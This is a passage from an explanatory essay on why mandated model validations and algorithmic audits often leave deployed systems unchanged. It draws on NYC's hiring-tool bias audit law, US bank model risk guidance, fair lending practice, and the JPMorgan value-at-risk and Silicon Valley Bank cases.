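# Why mandated independent model validations often fail to change deployed systems

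## The steps from a required review to a changed system

In a model validation, people who did not build a model check whether it is sound and fit for its use. A model is any method that turns data into an estimate, such as a formula that scores loan applicants or software that prices houses or ranks job applications. In an audit, the auditor checks a system, or a whole firm, against a stated rule or standard and writes a report. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" only for independent assessments that aim at accountability, so an engineer's own test run does not count. In practice validations and audits overlap, and "reviewer" here means anyone who carries out either.

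Lawmakers and regulators have called for such reviews in several industries. US bank regulators have published guidance on validating models since 2000, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the current version. Government examiners have long inspected how US lenders check their credit models for illegal discrimination. US mortgage lenders that use software to value homes must maintain quality controls over it. Credit rating agencies in the European Union must have staff outside the rating business review their methods. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of AI hiring tools. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have begun to give outside evaluators access, and legislators have begun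 to require such reviews by law.

In a required review, a competent independent reviewer is supposed to find what is wrong with the model, and the firm is then supposed to fix it. Often the model stays the same. Birhane and colleagues, who surveyed AI audits by academics, journalists, law firms, consultancies and governments, found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

### What "independent" can mean

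The reviewer may be another team in the same firm, an outside company that the firm hires, or a public body such as a bank regulator. Journalists, academics and campaign groups also test products without being asked.

The literature has no settled names for these arrangements. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) classes a consultancy that a firm pays to review its algorithm as an "external" auditor. Birhane and colleagues class it as "internal" because it has a contract with the firm, and they class the "independent auditors" of the Digital Services Act as internal for the same reason. Under an older convention described in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the same consultancy could be a "third party". A statute that requires an independent audit therefore settles very little unless it also specifies who hires the auditor and what the auditor may see.

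Each type of reviewer has a weakness. Internal reviewers can read the code and the data, but they answer to the same executives as the model's developers. Hired outsiders see only what their contract allows. Public bodies can often compel a firm to hand over documents but are short of staff. Raji and colleagues point to a 2022 bill in Congress that would have given the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, 75 new posts for overseeing algorithms. Uninvited outsiders can investigate any question but usually have no access. Researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist order when they studied how Facebook delivers advertisements.

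Raji and colleagues warn that an audit that is third-party in name can still work like a firm's review of itself if the firm picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and faces few obligations afterwards. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, made a similar point about banks in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They wrote that separate reporting lines may support independence, but that independence should be judged by actions and outcomes.

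### Disparate impact and the less harmful alternative

Of the many kinds of harm a reviewer can look for, discrimination has the longest record of routine measurement. Most of that measurement has been in US lending, which is also where much of the vocabulary comes from.

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whatever the intent. A lender that never looks at race can still produce a disparate impact, for example by relying on a variable correlated with race. A disparate impact is not automatically unlawful, since the lender may be able to justify the practice by a business need.

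The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's rate. Lenders call it the adverse impact ratio. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Suppose a bank's credit model approves 480 of 800 white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 has long been a warning sign under the four-fifths rule.

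Suppose an analyst builds a second version of the model that uses somewhat different inputs and predicts defaults about as well. It approves 464 of the white applicants (58%) and 106 of the Black applicants (53%). The bank still makes 570 loans, and the ratio of Black to white approval rates rises to 0.91. The second version is a less harmful alternative, meaning that it serves the same purpose about as well and does less harm. When the harm is a gap between protected groups, US lawyers call it a less discriminatory alternative. The bank compares the alternative with the baseline model, which is the one in use or about to go into use.

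Federal pressure to calculate disparate impact weakened in 2026, though the underlying statutes have not changed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the main US regulation on credit discrimination, effective 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Two organisations sued over the change in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). For employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in hiring rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. That opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face liability (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*).

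### Six steps

Between a legal demand for review and a changed system lie six steps:

1. The rule covers the system.
2. The review tests for the harm in question.
3. Someone looks for a less harmful alternative.
4. Whoever controls deployment accepts it.
5. The reviewer is free to report bad news.
6. Someone outside the firm acts if the firm does not.

Laws often cover less than their titles suggest. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders check their models for discrimination. They note that the legal regime covers institutions that give consumers credit but not the vendors of credit scores. In New York, employers largely judge for themselves whether the hiring law applies to their tools.

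A review of a covered system can still miss a harm that nobody thought to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested commercial face recognition software regularly for years without breaking the results down by demographic group. It measured the gaps between groups only after outside researchers had shown they existed, and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Bank validators look mainly for financial risk to the bank. Even when everyone agrees on what to examine, the result can depend on the choice of test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica argued that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and the debate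 that followed was largely about which statistical criterion an auditor should apply.

If the review finds the harm but no one has tested an alternative, an executive can only keep the model or do without it, and few firms will give up a credit model that makes money. With a tested alternative, the executive can instead decide how much accuracy to trade for a given reduction in harm. Corrections to a live model also have to come quickly, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* observes, which rules out retraining the whole model.

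The person who finds the alternative rarely decides whether to use it. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the fair lending team is "a legal advisor" and that an executive may, within policy, reject the alternative as not worth its cost and accept the legal risk.

Reviewers must also be able to deliver an unwelcome result. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. The technology later turned out to be central to the company's product plans.

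The remaining case is a firm that knows about the problem and does nothing. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) holds that accountability must include sanctions, and the regimes differ most in whether anyone can impose them. Lending has had supervision, meaning that regulators inspect firms routinely, without waiting for a complaint or a suspected breach. Examiners can tell a lender to correct a weakness, and an unresolved weakness can become a formal enforcement case. Employment law has almost no such supervision. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work, waits for someone to complain, and a rejected applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Most audit laws attach few binding consequences to a finding, meaning costs or restrictions that apply without the firm's consent.

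This process can often fail even when each step usually succeeds. To use invented numbers, if a model is harmful and each of the first five steps independently succeeds 80% of the time, about 33% of reviews (0.8^5) lead to a better system. If a regulator then overrules four out of five refusals, acceptance rises from 80% to 96%, but the overall figure rises only to 39%, because the regulator can do nothing about models that the rule left out or harms that nobody tested for.

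In practice the steps are not independent, though, so the arithmetic understates the regulator's effect. The people Black and colleagues interviewed said they tested models and searched for alternatives mainly because examiners would ask about it, and much less because of lawsuits. An outside body with real powers can therefore improve the earlier steps without using those powers. When a firm expects no consequences, it tends to do only as much testing and searching as will look adequate on paper.

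### What counts as a change

A review has changed a system when the people affected by the system are treated differently afterwards. The deployed system is the model as the firm uses it, including its thresholds, safeguards and human steps. A lender that lowers its cut-off score has therefore changed its system, even if the model's formula stays the same. Building a fairer model does not change the system until the lender starts using it.

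Withdrawal is the simplest kind of change. Birhane and colleagues credit the British legal group Foxglove, an outsider that nobody had asked to review the system, with helping to end the Home Office's use of an algorithm that sorted visa applications. A firm can also replace a model with another version, restrict its use (for example, by using it only for smaller loans or having a person decide every doubtful case), or recalibrate it so that its estimates match what really happens. The 2011 bank guidance allowed all of these. If validation found significant deficiencies, the regulators wanted the bank to stop using the model, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, they wanted the bank to reject the model.

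A new document, revised policy, committee or promise does not count as a change to the system. Black and colleagues describe a typical document, the business justification memo, which a lender prepares when a model it wants to launch shows a disparate impact. It lists the model's variables, its performance, the test results and any less discriminatory alternatives, with the reasons for adopting or rejecting them. The memo may be thorough and honest, and it may give an examiner something to challenge later, but the model can still launch unchanged. A poor audit report can do harm by lending credibility to a system that does not work properly. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) uses the established term for this, "audit washing", and cites research on the New York hiring audits, which can satisfy the law while assessing bias only in part.

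An adjusted model may do no better than the one it replaces, so the 2011 guidance recommended running both side by side and comparing their results with real outcomes before switching.

### Why success is hard to measure

The share of reviews that lead to a change is, on its own, weak evidence of how well validation works, because a sound model needs no change. If 100 validations lead to changes in ten models, that is a perfect record if only ten were defective, but a poor one if 60 were. Distinguishing these cases requires a count of defective models from a better review than the one being evaluated.

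Firms may also repair a model before the review. One lender in the study by Black and colleagues gives its developers an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias while they are building it, and limits how often they may run the tool. A problem that a developer removes then never becomes a finding, so a count of findings would miss the repair. The lawyer who described the tool also said that without the legal risk the firm would not review its models for discrimination at all, so the rules account for at least some of these repairs.

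Bank supervision is confidential, and Black and colleagues point out that lenders speak more candidly to an examiner who will not publish. Confidentiality also keeps outsiders from learning what examiners asked for and what banks did about it. Private reviews are often no more open. Birhane and colleagues looked at one law firm that markets its AI audits as "privileged and confidential" and could not tell what effect its work had on the systems it examined.

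The public record overrepresents failures because a scandal leaves court papers and news stories, while a validator who quietly gets a bad model shelved leaves only a line in an internal file. Counts that define impact loosely have the opposite bias. Birhane and colleagues deliberately used a broad definition, which included even press coverage of a neglected harm, and still called impact fairly uncommon. However, their sample of 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 consists mostly of work that no law required, so it is weak evidence about mandated reviews. Black and colleagues conducted interviews that are closer to the subject. They did not reach smaller institutions or state regulators, and they acknowledge that participants may have described their work in a flattering light. The participants' admissions of inaction are therefore more believable than their accounts of diligence.

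In 2011, bank regulators wrote that a validation team could demonstrate its influence through a pattern of actual instances in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of the team's work. The Federal Reserve's current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* omits this sensible measure, though it still calls for reviewers with the standing to bring about change.

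## When the employer decides whether the audit law applies

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" on job applicants or employees up for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. Because the summaries must be public, researchers could look for them without needing permission. Most of the employers they checked had published none, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those employers had broken the law.

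### Which tools the law covers

The statute covers software that turns data into a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, which the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, limited that last phrase to three situations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023): the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including a person's judgement.

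Suppose a firm ranks applicants by combining a résumé score from software with a recruiter's rating. The law applies if the software's score carries 60% of the weight but not if each carries 50%, although the software is the same and a low score can still get an applicant rejected. If the recruiter just glances at the score before deciding, there is no weight for an inspector to check. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that a job seeker could meet the same vendor's tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one. They knew of no vendor whose product replaced human discretion entirely, so in practice coverage depends on how much the tool "assists". Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, cite research on the rule-making which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

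Some uses fall outside the law. According to the city's guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer needs no audit for software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The law makes the employer, not the vendor that built the tool, responsible for the audit, though the employer typically leases the software and cannot see how it works.

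The employer also decides first whether the law covers its tool, and its decision is usually final. The employer does not have to register the tool or tell the city why it thinks the tool is exempt, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge its decision. Vendors help employers decide. ADP (2026), a payroll and personnel software company, tells customers that it does not believe its Profile Relevance tool falls under the New York law if they use it as intended, and advises them to consult a lawyer. The tool keeps every applicant in the queue that the recruiter sees. ADP may well be right about the intended use, but under the city's rule, coverage depends on how each customer's recruiters actually use the tool's output.

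### An audit with no failing score

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by comparing its selection rate with that of the most selected group. For a tool that only scores people, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor does this for men and women, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two, which makes 23 impact ratios in a full audit. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not require tests for age or disability.

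The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing firms in the law's first 16 months, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half the reports.

No audit result counts as a failure under Local Law 144. In its guidance, the city's DCWP says the law requires an audit but no particular response to the results, so an employer does not have to stop using a tool under this law even if the audit seems to show a disparate impact. The final rule gives an example in which software scores applicants for "culture fit" and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, for an impact ratio of 0.33. Once the employer has published that figure and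 given applicants notice, it has met its duties under the law. It does not have to look for a less discriminatory version of the tool or explain why it is keeping the old one, whereas the largest online platforms in the EU must at least respond publicly to their auditors.

The four-fifths rule, from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, was an obvious candidate for a failing score. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has itself called the test "merely a rule of thumb".

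The city could have addressed low ratios without setting a fixed limit, for instance by requiring an explanation or a search for alternatives whenever a ratio was low and the group was large enough for the figure to be meaningful. There are good reasons not to turn a rule of thumb into a legal limit. In small groups, a few people can change the ratio a lot. The 0.33 in the city's example comes from three of 12 Asian women scoring above the median, and if three more had done so, it would have been 0.67. In large groups, a ratio above 0.8 can hide a lot of harm. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the tool selects 50% of the men and 42% of the women, the ratio is 0.84, but 800 fewer women get through.

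Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the tool, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those claims. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had promised employers any protection for results they publish under a local law, so an employer that posts a low ratio may be supplying evidence for a lawsuit. The fine for not complying is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, well below what a discrimination case can cost. An employer that expects a poor result therefore has a financial reason to conclude that its tool is exempt.

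### 391 employers and 18 reports

In the first months of enforcement, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers on the websites of 391 employers. The students looked for two things the law requires: the audit summary and the notice telling applicants that software will assess them. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Wright and colleagues could count the employers that complied, but not those that broke the law. When an investigator finds no report, the employer may have broken the law or the law may not apply, and the investigator cannot tell which. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this problem. These rates therefore do not measure law-breaking, even though they look very low for a city where surveys suggest such software is common.

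They list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool. It may use one without having heard of the law, or have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have done an audit and kept it private to limit its legal risk. It may have put the document somewhere hard to find, or have sent the notice by e-mail or post, which the law allows. If the tool is covered, using it while still looking for an auditor is a breach, and so is hiding the results. Using no tool is legal, but an outsider can't tell which of the seven explanations applies.

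The same discretion distorts the published results. According to the summary by Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students collected were above 0.8. That could mean that hiring software is mostly fair, or that employers with good results published them while those with bad results decided they were exempt. Wright and colleagues suggest that discretion may explain the pattern.

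Neither study could observe whether employers dropped a tool, or asked the vendor to repair it, after a bad audit before launch. An employer that did so could then leave the bad result unpublished, because the law requires publication only for tools in use. The law would have succeeded, but the missing report would look the same as a breach. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The low count of reports is strong evidence that the public learns little from Local Law 144, but much weaker evidence that no employer changed a tool because of it.

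### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues did a longer and wider search, collecting every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

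In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96^23). The 53% therefore does not measure the share of tools that discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, where groups are smaller than in comparisons by sex alone and chance matters more. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

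The sample of 116 audits is also less varied than its size suggests. Several employers that used interview and assessment tools from the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue, Citizens and Pfizer, posted reports with identical figures, apparently from the same analysis. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Most of these audits covered HireVue tools at four employers, so those four must account for more than a quarter of the sample.

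A bigger problem is that many audits do not describe the employer that posted them. The rule lets an auditor pool data from every employer that uses a tool, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some data or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose a large employer puts 900 men and 900 women through a tool, which selects 450 of each. A smaller employer puts through 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selects 50 men and 20 women. The smaller employer's own impact ratio is 0.40. In the pooled data, the tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, so the ratio is 0.94, and the smaller employer can post that figure on its website. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into its audit.

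The test for scoring tools has a similar defect. The auditor counts who scored above the median, but few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The official ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if 15 of the top 20 scores belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33. Applicants are affected by the deployed system, including the employer's cut-off, and an auditor can follow the city's formula exactly without examining that system.

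About 16% of the audit reports relied on "test data" instead of data from real applicants. Most (75%) used historical data from real hiring, and the researchers could not identify the type for the remaining 9%. The rule allows test data when there is too little real data for a statistically significant result, and the city set no standards for it, to leave room for good practice to develop. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function in Python, so the results had no bearing on whether the tool treats anyone unfairly. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

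Yearly audits might have shown whether tools improved, but employers and auditors often erased the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Of the 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 with a successor from 2024. Some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the first audit. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a different ratio in 2024 came from a repaired tool, a fairer replacement, a new set of applicants or a new way of grouping the data.

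Firms still advertised their results. One vendor wrote in the public version of its audit that the audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but that version did not give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard based only on test data showed green for every result. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

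### What missing data does to a ratio

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Applicants can decline to state either, and the city forbids auditors to guess, for example from names. The auditor must report how many applicants have missing information but leaves them out of the calculation. In several audits, far more applicants had missing information than complete information.

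Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants whose group is unknown could change the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and another *x* applicants' group is unknown. If all *x* belong to this group, its true selection rate is between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the tool rejected all of them, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected all of them. Dividing both figures by the highest group's selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

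Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The reported ratio is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84, which is above four-fifths. Suppose another 20 women applied but did not state their sex. If the tool rejected all 20, the women's rate is 42/120, or 35%, and the ratio is 0.70. If it selected all 20, the rate is 62/120, or about 52%, and the ratio is 1.03. The published 0.84 is therefore compatible with both a clear warning sign and a slight advantage for women.

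Published ratios are less informative for smaller groups. In one worked example in the city's rule, 18 of 41 Native American applicants are selected, for a ratio of 0.85, with a note that 250 people of unknown sex or race are left out. If all 250 were Native American, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78, depending on how many of them were selected.

Nobody expects all the missing applicants to come from one group, but under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could examine might really be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The second assumption is more natural, but it may also be wrong, because people who expect discrimination may be more reluctant to state their race.

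Auditors could easily narrow the range by publishing how many applicants of unknown group the tool selected. They already have this figure, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing it, but the city does not require it. If the tool selected nine of the 20 people in the example above, the women's selection rate is lowest if only the 11 it rejected are women (42/111, or 38%) and highest if only the nine it selected are (51/109, or 47%). With the men's rate held at 50%, the range of possible ratios shrinks from 0.70–1.03 to 0.76–0.94.

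### An agency that waits for complaints

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to find violations, rather than on routine inspections like those bank examiners conduct. Few rejected applicants know enough to complain to either DCWP or the EEOC. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that found DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective, partly because complaints weren't getting through to the agency. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

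The agency had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Its authors, Timko and Schmidt, write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures. No tribunal has ruled on the 17 potential violations, but the difference between the two reviews suggests that the agency was not looking hard. It mostly did not use its written procedure for such reviews or its access to expert advice from the city's technology office.

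The 32 companies were also an odd choice for review, because they came from lists, compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published an audit. The lists did not include employers that had decided the law did not apply to them. Even with a perfect review, the city would have learned nothing about that larger group, where the most serious breaches are likely.

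DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first claim carries little weight because the agency had hardly searched. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some of them. The accepted changes should help DCWP judge the audits and complaints that reach it, but it refused the changes that would have uncovered employers wrongly treating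 themselves as exempt.

The agency's attitude may have changed since then. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that he stressed the enforcement of existing laws in a speech that autumn. More inspectors would help with missing and defective audits. They could also ask an employer how its recruiters use a score, which no outside researcher can do. They could not make an employer withdraw a tool because of a low ratio,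 since that does not violate Local Law 144.

### Federal retreat and other states' laws

The four-fifths rule is losing its federal backing. The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which the Office of Legal Counsel rejected in June. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins reported in the summer of 2026 that the federal agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. Experts interviewed for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) warned employers not to treat the change as permission to stop testing.

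The New York audit has no threshold, so it does not depend on the four-fifths rule, but it does depend on another federal document, a form called the EEO-1. The city's law requires auditors to compare the groups that employers are "required" to report to the EEOC on that form, and the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish it. If the EEOC does so, employers could argue that there are no longer any groups to compare, unless the city writes its own list.

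States that have legislated since New York have taken different approaches, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) compare two of them in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have committed a civil rights violation if they use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, or use it without telling employees. Illinois does not require employers to commission an audit to look for discrimination, and in June the state postponed its detailed rules on notifying employees.

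Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of an audit. Its definition is wider, covering any tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, which would probably include a score that counts for half. The law also gives employers a reason to test voluntarily, because a court hearing a discrimination suit may take their anti-bias testing into account.

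## What bank model validation tests for

US bank regulators have long expected more of banks than New York City expects of employers. Until April 2026, they used SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) on how a bank should check almost every model it uses. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance was meant to stop banks from losing money through bad models, so a bank could follow all of it and still keep a model that treats customers badly.

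### From the inventory to the back-test

The process starts with an inventory, a list of every model the bank uses, is building or has recently retired. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted each entry to include the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned validations. Managers had to report new and changed models promptly, and the bank's internal auditors checked that the list was complete. A bank could still leave a model off, but its auditors or a government examiner might find it in use. A New York employer that wrongly decides its hiring tool is exempt is much less likely to be found out.

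Validators then assess conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design makes sense. They read the documentation, question the assumptions and choice of variables, and check whether the data resemble the customers or markets the model is meant for. They also change the inputs slightly to see how much the output moves, because a large jump can mean the model is unstable. The regulators also wanted them to compare the model with other theories and approaches. This resembles the search for a less harmful alternative, but validators compare models on accuracy and stability, and nobody has to measure how each would affect customers.

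Monitoring begins once the bank is using the model. Staff check that the data feeds are still correct and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They compare the model's output with a benchmark, such as a vendor's model or credit bureau data. They also study overrides, in which employees ignored or altered the output. If employees override a model often, or get better results when they do, the model probably needs rebuilding.

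In outcomes analysis, validators compare the model's predictions with what happened. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses data from a period the developers did not use to build the model. Validators often back-test value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a portfolio's one-day VaR is $10 million at the 99% level, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. If it loses more than that on 12 days in a year, the model almost certainly understates the risk, and under international capital rules the bank may have to hold more capital. Validators should also check whether these losses cluster, since their number over a year can match the model's prediction even if the model fails whenever market conditions worsen.

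Back-tests may take years to reveal a mortgage model's errors. For such models, the regulators asked for early-warning measures as well. They also expected banks to review every model at least once a year, although the review could simply confirm that the earlier validation still held.

### Effective challenge

A validator's criticism is useful only if the bank acts on it. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC used the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

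Reviewers have better incentives when they do not build or use the model and when their pay and appraisals reward critical work. The regulators said that users will question a result that hurts them, but seldom one that gives them an advantage, and that they may conclude a model is safe simply because its results look good for the bank. A trading desk, for example, has little reason to complain about a risk model that makes its positions look too safe.

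A competent reviewer understands both the mathematics and the line of business, but it is harder to guarantee that the reviewer has influence. The regulators wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems higher up, and to report to someone senior enough to get those problems fixed. They also wanted risk-control staff to have the power to restrict a model's use. These staff could let a bank use a model temporarily without the normal validation, but other controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation, had to limit that power.

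All of these people work for the bank or under contract to it, and the board decides how much model risk to tolerate. A validator who is right about a model can still be overruled, and under SR 11-7 it was up to government examiners to notice when that kept happening.

### Guidance with examiners behind it

SR 11-7 was guidance, so a bank did not break the law merely by departing from it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the guidance's legal status in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019). The Federal Reserve told GAO that such letters do not bind institutions. GAO agreed, but concluded that SR 11-7 was still a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, partly because of its substantial impact on banks. This did not make the guidance enforceable, but it meant that the Federal Reserve should have submitted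 SR 11-7 to Congress, which it had not done.

The guidance had its impact through examinations. The Federal Reserve examines banks both on site and remotely, and GAO notes that it keeps full-time examiners at the largest ones. According to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied SR 11-7, both banks and supervisors were to use the guidance when assessing how a bank manages its models. A bank that skipped a validation could therefore expect questions from examiners using the same guidance.

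Banks responded by spending substantial sums on regular validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts. This is good evidence that examiners can make firms carry out reviews, but weaker evidence that the models improved, since a bank can spend heavily on all three and still approve a bad model.

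### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan Chase did that less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared. In 2012 its Chief Investment Office lost billions of dollars in London on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will fail to pay their debts. A US Senate subcommittee and the bank published reports on the losses in 2013.

In January 2012 the portfolio's VaR exceeded its limit. The office already had a new VaR model in development, and the bank's model reviewers approved it at the end of the month. The new model cut the measured risk by about half, which brought the office back under its limit. Its traders kept adding to their positions.

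The reviewers knew that the model had defects. It ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying data between them by hand, and its developers had done little back-testing. The reviewers approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but the office never finished the work. The bank's own inquiry found some evidence that pressure from the business had rushed the review.

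Losses grew through the spring, and in May the bank abandoned the model and went back to the old one. It then found a mistake in a spreadsheet. To calculate how much a rate had moved, the modeller had meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so the mistake halved every movement calculated this way and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The inquiry could not determine exactly how much this lowered the VaR.

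The reviewers identified the spreadsheets as a weak point, but nobody with the power to withdraw the model did so when the repairs weren't made. JPMorgan treated the approval as final and the conditions as tasks to finish later, instead of imposing the very tight constraints that SR 11-7 called for. The traders benefited from the low figure, so they had no reason to object.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

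Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, but customers could withdraw their deposits at any time. The following month, the Federal Reserve published a review of the failure and of its own supervision of the bank.

In 2022 the bank's interest-rate model showed a breach of an internal risk limit. The bank responded by changing the model to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. It could instead have reduced the risk, for example by selling some of the bonds.

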